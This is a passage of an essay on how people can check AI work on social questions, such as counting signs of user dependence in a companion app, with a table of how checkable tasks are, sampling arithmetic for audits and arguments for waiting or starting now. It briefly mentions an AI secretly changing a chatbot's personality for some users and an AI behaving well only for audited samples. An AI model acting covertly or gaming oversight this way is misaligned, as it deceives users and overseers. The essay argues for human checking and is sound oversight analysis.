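| Listing possible harms of an app | Read the list and reject weak ideas, though omissions stay hidden | Little |
| Forecasting the result of next year's survey | Compare the forecast with the survey | Little, once the AI has a good record |
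| Counting signs of dependence in conversations | Reread a random sample | Some |
| Forecasting teenagers' friendships in 2031 | Wait until 2031 | A lot |
| Secretly changing a chatbot's personality for users it classes as dependent | Outsiders cannot check | Very much |
| Making a decision that nobody can reverse | Discover the mistake too late | Very much |

People do not have to check everything. Suppose an AI misjudges 5% of conversations. If people reread 59 conversations chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake:

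1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

Unannounced checks on real work also have an advantage over tests before release. People choose which answers to reread after the AI has given them, so it cannot behave well only for the sample. But these checks work only for tasks that an AI repeats many times. When an AI recommends a single irreversible decision, the people approving it must either trust the recommendation or work out the answer themselves.

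AI is also improving quickly at tasks whose results can be checked. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at such tasks, in a summary that Anthropic could review and edit. This progress may not extend to long-term social forecasts.

### Whether to wait or start now

On a strict reading of Amodei's conditions, people should wait. The trust condition rests on uncertain estimates, much of the law required by the government condition is missing, and commercial models serve several interests. Supporters of waiting can also argue that limited uses tend to expand. For example, because the AI has nearly always been right, the staff of the companion app might go from rereading every flagged conversation in January to one in ten by June and none by December. They might then believe its forecast about 2031 for the same reason, although its record contains no evidence about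 such forecasts.

A company could also use AI monitoring to avoid regulation. If it shows regulators a system that detects dependence, it may persuade them to leave its product alone, even if it rarely acts on what the system finds.

On the other reading, the conditions apply only to handing power to AI, and people can start now with uses they can check. Some side effects have already begun, and companies can use AI to make their products more absorbing whether or not the conditions hold. If everyone who wants to prevent harm waits, only the protective uses of AI will be delayed. People also need to practice checking AI's work to learn when it deserves more trust. And since no one will ever be certain that the conditions hold, waiting until they clearly do could delay the protective uses indefinitely.

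The case for starting now is stronger, if people decide in advance how much checking they will do. The makers of the companion app could promise to have outside reviewers reread 60 randomly chosen conversations a month, from users who have consented, and to stop relying on the AI's counts if the reviewers find more than a set number of mistakes. They could begin with a model they do not fully trust, as long as they kept this promise even after the first few months of good results.
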